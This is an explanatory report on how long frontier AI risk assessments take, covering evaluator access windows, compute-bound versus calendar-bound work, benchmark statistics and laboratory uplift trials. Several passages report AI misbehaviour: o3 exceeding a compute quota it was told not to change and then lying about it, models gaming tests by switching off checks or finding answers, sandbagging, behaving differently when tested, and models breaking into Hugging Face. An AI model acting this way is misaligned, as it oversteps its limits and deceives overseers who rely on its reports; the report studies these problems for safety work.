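# Which parts of a frontier AI risk assessment cannot be sped up, and how long a review they require

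## What a risk assessment contains and how much time it gets

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. Before a developer releases a new frontier model, its staff and some outside testers carry out a risk assessment, in which they try to find out what harm the model could do. They check, for instance, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives the people it works for. The developer usually publishes the main results in a system card, a technical document released with the model.

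More computers shorten some parts of a risk assessment, such as testing a model on a thousand written questions. They do not shorten an experiment in which volunteers learn laboratory work with a model's help, because the volunteers need time to learn. The length of a sound review therefore depends mostly on the work that more computers cannot speed up. Outside testers have had anything from three working days to several weeks.

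Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during and after training. Testers often begin on an early checkpoint because the developer is still working on the final version. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models released in April 2025, outside testers received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Later training can make the final version behave differently from an early checkpoint.

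### Who assesses a model

The developer's team runs the core of the assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes two stages. The team first measures the model's dangerous capabilities. If the model crosses a threshold in the developer's safety framework, the team adds safeguards, tests them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside assessors can rerun the developer's tests to check the results, apply their own methods, or only supply expertise that the developer lacks. The developer chooses when and how deeply to involve them.

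A handful of organisations do most of the outside testing that developers disclose. METR, a research nonprofit, measures what models can do on their own. Apollo Research tests for deception, SecureBio for dangerous biological knowledge, and Pattern Labs for hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, are government bodies that also test models before release. For o3 and o4-mini, CAISI tested cyber and biological capabilities. UK AISI tested those as well as chemistry and autonomy, and also tested an early version of the safeguards.

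All of these outsiders work under restrictions. METR explains alongside its proposal *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers supply access and usage. It also works under non-disclosure agreements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report, and OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

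### What the tests cover

Most of the published numbers come from capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could enable serious harm. OpenAI tested GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on biology and chemistry, nuclear and radiological weapons, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. The model correctly answered 56% of 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 40% for the average human in the comparison group. Some of these tests first need people to answer the questions. OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols to find out how experts score. OpenAI cautions that the model's scores on persuasion and autonomy are probably lower bounds, because better tools and prompts could raise them.

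Tests of tendencies examine what a model does when nobody has told it to misbehave, or when a goal and a rule conflict. Apollo Research gave o3 a training job that needed more than the 100 computing credits available, and told it not to change the quota. The model raised the quota to 500. When a simulated administrator later asked about this, the model claimed it had stayed within the original limit.

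A risk assessment also covers safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. Developers test versions of a model with and without them. On questions about one stage of making a biological weapon, which OpenAI calls "magnification", GPT-4.5 scored 59% before safety training and 0% after it, because it refused to answer. The 59% reflects what the model knows, and the refusals behind the 0% were responses to plain requests. A determined attacker would try to get around the safeguards, so finding out what they could get takes separate work by people skilled at such attacks.

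### From the end of training to release

As training nears its end, the developer picks a candidate checkpoint, runs its automatic tests and opens access to outside testers. Meanwhile it keeps changing the model. METR published a dated log of one such sequence, its evaluation of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025:

- On November 4, METR received an early checkpoint. The next day it gained access to the model's visible reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions about how the company had trained and used the model.
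- On November 7 it received a newer checkpoint, and on November 10 OpenAI's answers to the most critical questions.
- On November 11 OpenAI told METR to treat the newer checkpoint as final. A day later it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
- On November 14 METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report.

METR describes this as two weeks of evaluation. But except for passages on the early checkpoint, the results in its report date from after the warning, which came only two days before the draft.

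After testing, someone has to judge the results. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group does this. It determined that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. Some developers also let selected customers try the model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners.

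A developer may use a model widely inside the company before releasing it to the public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed developers about this. Outside tests of GPT-5 ended only after OpenAI had deployed the model broadly inside the company. xAI answered that outside tests of its model Grok 4 were complete before broad internal use. A review window counted back from the public launch can therefore miss weeks in which employees already rely on the model.

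### The disclosed access windows

An access window is the period for which an evaluator can use a model before its release. Developers do not routinely publish it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is the fullest collection of these windows and runs to April 2026. Its compiler, miclchen, had help from an AI model, made spot checks and corrections, and advises readers to consult the original documents.

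Other publications support several of the list's entries. METR confirms that it received GPT-4.5 a week before release, and SecureBio gives the same dates for GPT-5.5 as the list. The figures for o1-preview, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come only from the list's quotations, so they are a little less reliable.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Disclosed time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
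| GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch (inferred from an early-March start) | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 27, 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen; METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 16, 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's count, three weeks by METR's | OpenAI; miclchen |
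| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; first access four weeks before release | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | UK AISI | Access from September 22, seven days before release | miclchen; Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | US CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | miclchen |
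| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 23, 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days (April 2–9) | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Length not stated | METR |

Except for GPT-4o's and perhaps GPT-5's, every stated window is shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most evaluation methods.

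The rows are a poor sample of the industry, though. Many models went through outside testing for an undisclosed period, and some of the longest testing periods belong to developers that do not name their testers. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Google DeepMind reported that its longest continuous outside access to Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted between three and five weeks, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. Both figures come only from the companies. For Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the institute found no mention of outside testing. METR did evaluate DeepSeek models, but without the company's involvement.

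The checkpoint an evaluator tests may also differ from the released product. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter switched off. This is the right setting for measuring the model's knowledge, but it doesn't show how the product behaves with the filter on. SecureBio's access ended two weeks before OpenAI published the system card, so the model could have changed again in that time.

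An evaluator's working time can also be shorter than its access period. The bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took up a large part of METR's access period. An evaluator may also need days to set up its software, share one connection with other testers, or stop early to write up results. Stopping early could explain an apparent conflict over GPT-5. METR first had a checkpoint 28 days before release, but OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it gave outside evaluators was at most three weeks. METR handed over preliminary results on August 1, 22 days after it started.

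### Reports of shrinking windows

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The reported cut affected both OpenAI's staff and other groups that assess its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which also reports one current tester's view that the company should be growing more cautious. When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, which sets its thresholds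 for dangerous capabilities.

The disclosed testing periods partly fit this account. OpenAI began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before launch, and METR had a week or less with o1-preview and GPT-4.5. But these periods are only partly comparable, because an open-ended search by dozens of experts is a different job from a run of METR's task suite. METR also got more time later, with two to three weeks for o3, which OpenAI released five days after the newspaper's report, and three weeks for GPT-5 that summer.

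In July 2026 testers complained again, this time about more than one company. Some told the news site Axios that they had far less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, testers also get less done in a day of access, because larger tests use more computing power and cost more, and because researchers often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers and hit the usage cap before they can finish a thorough evaluation. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the problem to the fact that access is voluntary: companies choose to grant it, and evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. Axios quoted no developer in reply on testing time and gave no figures by model, so the report is evidence of what some testers experience but only weak evidence of how common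 it is.

In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued instead that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable and misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. If he is right, part of the assessment has to happen earlier, and a longer wait before launch would not replace it.

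### The pace of release

Developers have a commercial reason to keep the window short. The research group Epoch AI combines many test scores into one index of model capability. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for as long. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. But the length of a lead varies widely. By Epoch AI's release dates, o1 led for 104 days until Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it on March 31, 2025, and o3 overtook Gemini 16 days later.

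Three weeks of testing is more than 40% of the seven weeks a model typically stays at the top, while UK AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 is less than a tenth. If only one developer added a month to its review, it could lose over half the time in which it has the best model on the market. If every developer added a month, each release would come later but their order would stay roughly the same, so how much a company loses by waiting depends heavily on what its rivals do. The seven-week figure somewhat overstates the rivalry between companies, because it counts models and a developer's new model sometimes overtakes its own previous one.

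The same pace strains the evaluators, who would have to assess a new leading model about every seven weeks to cover them all. METR's published list has no model evaluations in the seven months between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR spent part of that time on a broader risk assessment exercise.

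## Work that more computing power speeds up, and work that it does not

How much a developer gains from more computers depends on how much of the work the computers can share. Suppose an assessment contains W days of work that p machines can split evenly among themselves, and S days of work that nobody can split. The number of days it takes is then

T(p) = S + W/p

This is a form of Amdahl's law. In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a program that is not divided among processors limits how much extra processors can speed up the whole.

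If S, the part that cannot be divided among machines, takes 10 days, and W, the part that can, takes 30 days on one machine, then one machine needs 40 days in total. Ten machines finish W in 3 days, which brings the total to 13 days. A hundred machines bring it to 10.3 days, and adding more cannot bring it below 10. A developer that already has ten machines would save 1.5 days by doubling that number, but 5 days by halving S.

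The W part is compute-bound, meaning that more computing power finishes it sooner. The S part is calendar-bound, meaning that it takes some minimum time that more computing power does not shorten. The border between them can move. For example, only people used to read through a model's answers, but language models now do some of that reading.

### The critical path

The formula treats S and W as if one followed the other. In practice several lines of work run side by side, and the duration of the whole is the length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Planners call this chain the critical path. Here is an invented example:

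- Benchmarks: model arrives → set-up (1 day) → test runs (4 days) → checking (2 days)
- Experts: model arrives → search for dangerous behaviour (10 days) → write-up (2 days)
- When both are finished: judgement (2 days) → decision

The benchmark chain takes 7 days and the expert chain, which runs in parallel, takes 12. The decision comes after 14 days, two days after the expert chain ends. Ten times the computing power would cut the test runs from four days to less than half a day, but it would not bring the decision forward, because the benchmark chain already finishes five days before the expert chain.

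If the developer calls in the experts only when the benchmarks look worrying, the two chains run one after the other and the decision comes after 21 days. In this case, ten times the computing power does help, cutting the time to 17.4 days. Starting the experts on the first day would save more, a week, but the developer would then pay for expert searches on models that turn out not to need them.

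### Where the fixed time comes from

Calendar-bound time has four main sources:

- The thing being measured takes time. Cells grow in a dish at their own speed, and a user's emotional dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop. Hiring more staff doesn't help here either.
- People work and learn at human speed. Extra people can share out some tasks, such as reading transcripts. But ten volunteers do not learn a laboratory technique in a tenth of the time that one needs.
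- Each result decides the next test. An evaluator watches the model fail, guesses at the reason, changes the prompt or the tools and tries again. If a search needs ten such rounds of a day each, ten teams can explore more directions, but none of them reaches the tenth round sooner.
- Permissions or recruitment must come first. An ethics board may have to approve a trial, and lawyers may have to agree on what an outside tester can see and publish. METR waited five of its roughly ten days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for OpenAI's answers to its most critical questions.

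It also matters whether a step needs the final model. Evaluators can write questions and find out how human experts score on them long before the model exists. Combining this with the first distinction gives four kinds of work:

| | Needs the final model | Does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-bound | Running a benchmark on the release candidate | Running the same benchmark on older models for comparison |
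| Calendar-bound | Experts searching for ways around its safeguards | Writing questions, recruiting volunteers, getting approvals |

A developer can use more computing power to shorten the work that depends on it, and can finish work that doesn't need the final model before the review starts. The minimum length of the review is set by the work that needs the final model and takes a fixed amount of calendar time. Some of that work can be done earlier by testing a checkpoint, but only as far as the results still hold for the released version.

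### A benchmark run, step by step

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Running benchmarks is the part of an assessment most limited by computing power, though people still do much of the work. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a step-by-step guide for outside evaluators. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan.

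Evaluators can do most of the set-up in advance. They decide what to measure, choose a benchmark, and settle how to word the prompts, how much reasoning to allow the model and how to score its answers. But a prompt that suits one model can make another look weak, so they also need some time with the new model to adjust the prompts. The guidance recommends adjusting the prompts on one set of questions and taking the reported score from another, because otherwise evaluators may tune the prompts to the questions they report on. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

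**Sampling.** The evaluators then send the questions to the model and collect its answers. Many machines can share this work because no answer depends on another. If the evaluators ask each of 350 questions ten times and each answer takes a minute, collecting the 3,500 answers takes 58 hours one at a time, or 35 minutes a hundred at a time. Collecting all 3,500 at once takes as long as the slowest answer. Adding more machines doesn't shorten the run further, because a model writes each answer from beginning to end, so two machines cannot each write half.

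More questions also make the score more precise. If a model answers a share q of n questions correctly, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the score, is roughly

√(q(1 − q)/n)

The standard error of GPT-4.5's 56% score on 350 virology questions is 2.7 percentage points. Chance in the choice of questions could plausibly put the score anywhere from 51% to 61%, still well above the human average of 40%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many, in this case 1,400. If the evaluators had kept only 30% of the 350 questions for the final score, the error would have been 4.8 points.

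Asking the same questions again helps less. Part of the error comes from the model answering the same question differently on different attempts, and repeats average that out. The rest comes from the questions themselves, since another 350 might have been easier or harder. With k attempts at each question the standard error is

√((B + V/k)/n)

where B is the variance between questions and V the average variance between attempts at one question. If B is 0.15 and V about 0.10, ten attempts per question reduce the error in the GPT-4.5 example from 2.7 points to 2.1, and a thousand attempts leave it at 2.1. Lowering it further takes new questions, and subject experts have to write or at least check those.

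An outside tester often cannot choose p. If the shared, rate-limited connections that testers described to Axios allowed only two requests at a time, the 35-minute run above would take 29 hours. The developer could end this wait by raising the limit, so it should not count as time that a review inherently needs, even if it looks like calendar-bound work to the tester.

**Scoring.** A computer can mark multiple-choice answers immediately. For open-ended answers, evaluators usually have another language model do the grading, using a marking guide written by subject experts. This work can be split among machines as easily as sampling can. But people have to check that the grader marks as an expert would, by scoring a representative sample by hand and comparing the results. They may also have to revise the marking guide after seeing the first answers, if the new model solves problems in ways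 the guide's writers did not foresee.

Checking an evaluation takes up much of the human time. The International Network advises evaluators to begin with small runs, then alternate between small and larger ones until they trust the set-up. Each round of debugging has to wait for the one before. The total score can still hide faults, because a model that refuses to answer, misreads an instruction or puts its answer in the wrong format gets the same zero as a model that does not know the answer. The evaluator may also be using a faulty copy of the model, for instance one that its host has compressed to save memory. Comparing a few results with the developer's published scores can expose this, but a new model may not have any yet.

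Other faults make a score too high. Models have found ways to pass a test without solving the task, such as looking up the answers online, switching off a failing check or finding a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators look for this by reading transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. They cannot read them all in a large run, so they have language models scan for suspicious passages, and more computing power speeds up that scan. People still have to label a sample by hand to measure how much the scan misses, and decide what to do about the cases it finds. If the cheating was widespread, they may have to close the loophole and run that part again.

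A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests it is being tested. Scanners can find transcripts in which the model mentions this, but a model that doesn't mention it may still have noticed, and researchers have no established way to measure that. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognise when they are being evaluated. A larger evaluation run does not help, because the same doubt applies to the additional answers.

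The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that the institute could complete a set of automated tests within a few days, but needed one to two weeks for the whole process, including quality assurance and reporting. If the tests take three days out of ten, seven days of work would remain even if computers could run the tests instantly. These figures date from before February 2025, and AI tools may have shortened the checking since. Still, the institute had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which left little time to repeat a test if the checks revealed a fault.

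### Why strong scores no longer settle the question

For a long time, benchmark runs alone were enough to complete an assessment because the models scored so poorly. A model that cannot identify why a laboratory protocol failed is unlikely to be able to guide a beginner through one. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still reported that even the company's most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity.

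Evaluators can't tell whether a model is dangerous from the fact that it beats experts on the same questions. Once nearly every new frontier model does so, the result hardly separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Answering written questions well is also different from getting a beginner through real laboratory work, and one laboratory trial contradicted what benchmark scores had led people to expect.

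*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. A benchmark score mostly helps estimate the chance of success, and often only one part of it, so an evaluator would need to know much more to estimate the harm. If an attack has several phases that must all succeed, its chance of success is the product of the chances for each phase. With five phases at 50% each, an attack succeeds about 3% of the time. Help that makes one phase certain to succeed raises that to 6%, while help that lifts all five to 90% raises it to 59%. An evaluator can't tell which of these is closer to the truth from a top score on questions about a single phase.

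Anterola and colleagues had somewhat better evidence for cyberattacks, including tests of AI agents on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, but most of the numbers they used were their own illustrative estimates. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold. Evidence is therefore scarcest for biological weapons, where it is also among the slowest to collect.

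Evaluators respond by writing harder tests, but these can also require work that more computing power does not speed up. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test that becomes public can also end up in the training data of later models. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, said that if every model scores 95%, the companies may be training on the benchmark.

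A low score is still the easiest way to justify ending a review early, provided evaluators can rule out two other explanations for it. The evaluators may have used the model poorly, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging as an area for further research.

### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and its testing had to keep up. The April 2025 version of the framework therefore separates fast capability evaluations from slow ones.

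Scalable evaluations are automated tests of proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for a dangerous capability. OpenAI sets a score called an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance. A model that reaches this score may be dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Every model the framework covers undergoes these tests before release.

Deep dives collect further evidence on whether the results of the scalable evaluations are correct. They can include searches by human experts, consultations, biological laboratory studies, independent outside assessments and anything else that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group requests. Nearly all of this work takes calendar time that more computing power cannot shorten.

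The advisory group receives the scalable results in a report and can respond in three ways. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, in which case OpenAI needs suitable safeguards. It can find that the model has not crossed it, if the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds. Or it can recommend a deep dive, if it needs more evidence to decide. A model with low scores can therefore pass using only evidence that is quick to gather. If the scores are high, OpenAI either accepts that the model has crossed the threshold or looks for evidence that it has not, which takes longer to gather.

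OpenAI also describes "periodic" deep dives that validate the scalable tests. A team can do these between releases, on a model that is already available, to learn what a given benchmark score means in practice, so they add no time to the next model's review. However, a new model's review does have to wait for any deep dive that the advisory group orders because of that model's scores. The framework's description of deep dives gives no duration for either kind, so a developer in a hurry could order a short one.

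OpenAI treats any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that such tests are meant to find an upper bound. The objection is fair, because a company must know the most a model can do before calling it safe. Deep dives can bring the two bounds closer together, but a search that finds nothing may only have been too short.

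OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, keeps this division. It explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the EU, and it applies alongside the older document. Automated tests again come first, and expert searches and outside evaluations supply evidence to validate them. OpenAI adds that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a model that passes them has not necessarily reached it. Where OpenAI could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, it has treated the model as having reached it.

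In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. None of the nine posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9 is a new version. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, OpenAI says it now believes that structured safety documentation should be required before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. This change would put a review inside the training period, before there is a finished model to test.

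The UK AI Security Institute arrived at a similar arrangement with three tiers, which it described as an ideal still in progress. Automated tests come first, and a worrying or surprising result triggers the next tier:

| Tier | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tests | A few days; 1–2 weeks with quality assurance and reporting |
| 2 | Hand-made prompts and tools, new attack strategies, some expert searching | 1–2 weeks |
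| 3 | Full expert searches, sometimes trials with human participants | Several weeks |

Triggering saves effort but takes more calendar time, as in the invented example above. If each tier waits for the previous one to finish, two to four weeks pass before the third begins. Most of the access windows that developers have disclosed would have ended by then.

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra roughly followed this sequence. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels in its framework. It then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. On September 1, 25 days later, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet that level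 because, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI does not call these two stages "scalable evaluation" and "deep dive", and the 25 days are at most a rough guide to how long the testing took, because the company was also strengthening its safeguards in that time.

Developers could skip much of the slow work if fast results reliably predicted slow ones. They would run the slow study once, learn which benchmark scores correspond to which real dangers, and then rely on the benchmark. OpenAI's periodic deep dives and the UK AI Security Institute's trials with human participants are partly used to make this comparison. But the institute considers it an open scientific question how far one tier's results can substitute for those of a higher tier. The predictions are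 also least reliable for the newest models, because the comparisons come from older models with lower scores.

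## Trials that measure what AI adds to human ability

The slow study in that comparison is usually an uplift trial. Researchers give two groups of people the same task, let one group use AI models and the other only the internet, and compare the results. The difference, called uplift, matches what a safety framework covers more closely than a benchmark score does, because it depends on what people manage to do with a model's advice.

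*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025 with a researcher from METR. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for it and had one seat on the advisory board, but no authority over the design.

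### The stages of a trial

Every trial starts from a threat model, which describes who might do harm and what skills and resources they have. In this trial, that person was a beginner working alone without a teacher. The threat model determines whom the researchers recruit and which tasks they set. The tasks must also be safe, so they can only resemble the dangerous work. The team split making a virus into separate steps with low-risk materials, and participants never carried out the whole sequence.

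Researchers then pilot the tasks to find out how hard they are. From pilot simulations, the team expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and chose the number of participants accordingly. The actual rates were about a third of the expected figure for the internet group and an eighth for the AI group. The warm-up task was also harder than expected, and on the second day the team added a lower pass mark so that people could move on. A larger pilot might have caught both problems but would have lengthened the preparation.

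An ethics board has to approve the plan and any later change to it. Recruitment was also demanding, because the team needed adults who had at most two weeks of laboratory experience and were free for eight weeks. The team aimed for 160 participants and enrolled 153. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to the two groups.

During the trial, participants handed in samples under code names, and staff scored them without knowing which group they came from. Otherwise, a scorer who expected AI to help might have judged borderline samples from the AI group more leniently. The team also wrote its analysis code before learning who was in which group.

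| Stage | Duration in this trial | Possible before the model exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model, task design, piloting, ethics approval, recruitment | No separate figures; the whole project took over a year | Yes |
| Training of participants | Four hours on using AI, plus laboratory safety | Yes, with an older model |
| Randomisation | A single draw | Yes |
| The trial | Eight weeks | No |
| Blinded scoring | Mostly alongside the trial | No |
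| Analysis and writing | Six months from the last session to the paper | Only the plan and the code |

According to METR's account, the project cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR predicts that later trials will go faster because the team has already solved many of the practical problems. Most of the preparation does not require the new model. If the participants are trained and the analysis code is ready, a developer could probably have the main result soon after the last session, so the work that must wait for the model takes a little over eight weeks.

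### What the Active Site trial found

The participants, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025, and worked on five tasks without instruction. The 77 people in the AI group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had search engines, videos and online textbooks, and the team blocked AI tools on their devices and on the network.

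The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. Hong and colleagues give the ratio of the two rates as 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

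The results on individual tasks favor AI somewhat more. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, against 55% of the other group. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% against 18%). Its participants ordered their materials for this task sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences or named the wrong materials.

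Because so few people completed the core tasks, the team fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks. From this model, the team estimated that AI help multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect is positive. The team chose this analysis after seeing the data, which makes it weaker evidence than a test chosen in advance, but it uses hundreds of task results, while the main outcome is based on nine successes.

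The result surprised many experts. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat afterwards. The lower estimates seem reasonable for beginners using mid-2025 models, since the trial makes a very large effect unlikely. But it does not rule out a smaller effect, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

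### Why more participants do not bring the answer sooner

The usual way to get a clearer answer is to recruit more people. Suppose a share p₁ of the internet group succeeds and a share p₂ of the AI group. By the normal approximation, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ depends on the significance level (the false-alarm rate the researchers accept) and z₂ on the power (the chance of detecting a real difference). With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85.

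Telling a success rate of 5% from one of 20% then takes 73 people per group, about as many as each group in the Active Site trial had. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 430 per group. The approximation is rough when successes are this rare, which is why Hong and colleagues switched to an exact test. A trial the size of theirs could therefore detect a fourfold increase fairly reliably but would probably miss a doubling, and a doubling could matter a great deal if many people tried.

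If costs grew in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 860 people would cost over $10 million. METR describes most of the costs as fixed, so the real figure may be lower. But the larger trial would still take eight weeks, because each participant needs that time to learn and carry out the tasks. It could take longer if the laboratory has room for only 150 people at a time, because each group would have to wait for the previous one to finish.

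Researchers also disagree about how much certainty a trial should provide. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, and ask for 95% power. This raises the two group sizes to 120 and 715. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims, which at 80% power takes 123 and 733 people per group. Both standards require about the same number of people, but the first reduces missed dangers and the second reduces false alarms. For a release decision, higher power is the better use of the extra people, because requiring stronger proof of uplift makes it easier for a dangerous model to pass.

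The choice of task can matter more than the number of participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. Such tasks reduce the number of participants needed if AI adds a fixed number of percentage points to the success rate. Detecting a 15-point increase takes 73 people per group when 5% succeed without AI, and 167 when half do. But if AI multiplies the success rate, these tasks require more participants. Detecting a 1.42-fold increase takes about 2,000 people per group when 5% succeed without AI, and about 80 when half do.

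Measuring intermediate steps, which more people complete, therefore gives a clearer result with the same number of participants. In the Active Site trial, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. But someone who completes the early steps and fails at the last one has not made a virus, so a trial that measures only early steps also needs an argument about what success at those steps implies for completing the whole process.

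Shortening the trial would leave participants less time to succeed, and success was already too rare. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need to last longer.

### Eight weeks against the release schedule

The trial's 39 sessions are almost twice the EU code's 20 business days. They also lasted slightly longer than a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. By METR's count, four new frontier models came out during the trial.

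If an eight-week trial with trained participants had started on the day METR first received a GPT-5 checkpoint, it would have ended on September 4, 2025, four weeks after the model's public release.

The Active Site team gave its participants GPT-5 on the day of its release, session 28 of 39, and Claude Opus 4.1 at session 35. This kept the AI group's tools close to what a real user would have had that summer. But the result averages over a changing set of models, so it doesn't show the effect of GPT-5 alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the model version fixed, which gives a clear result for one model, though that model may be out of date by the end of the trial.

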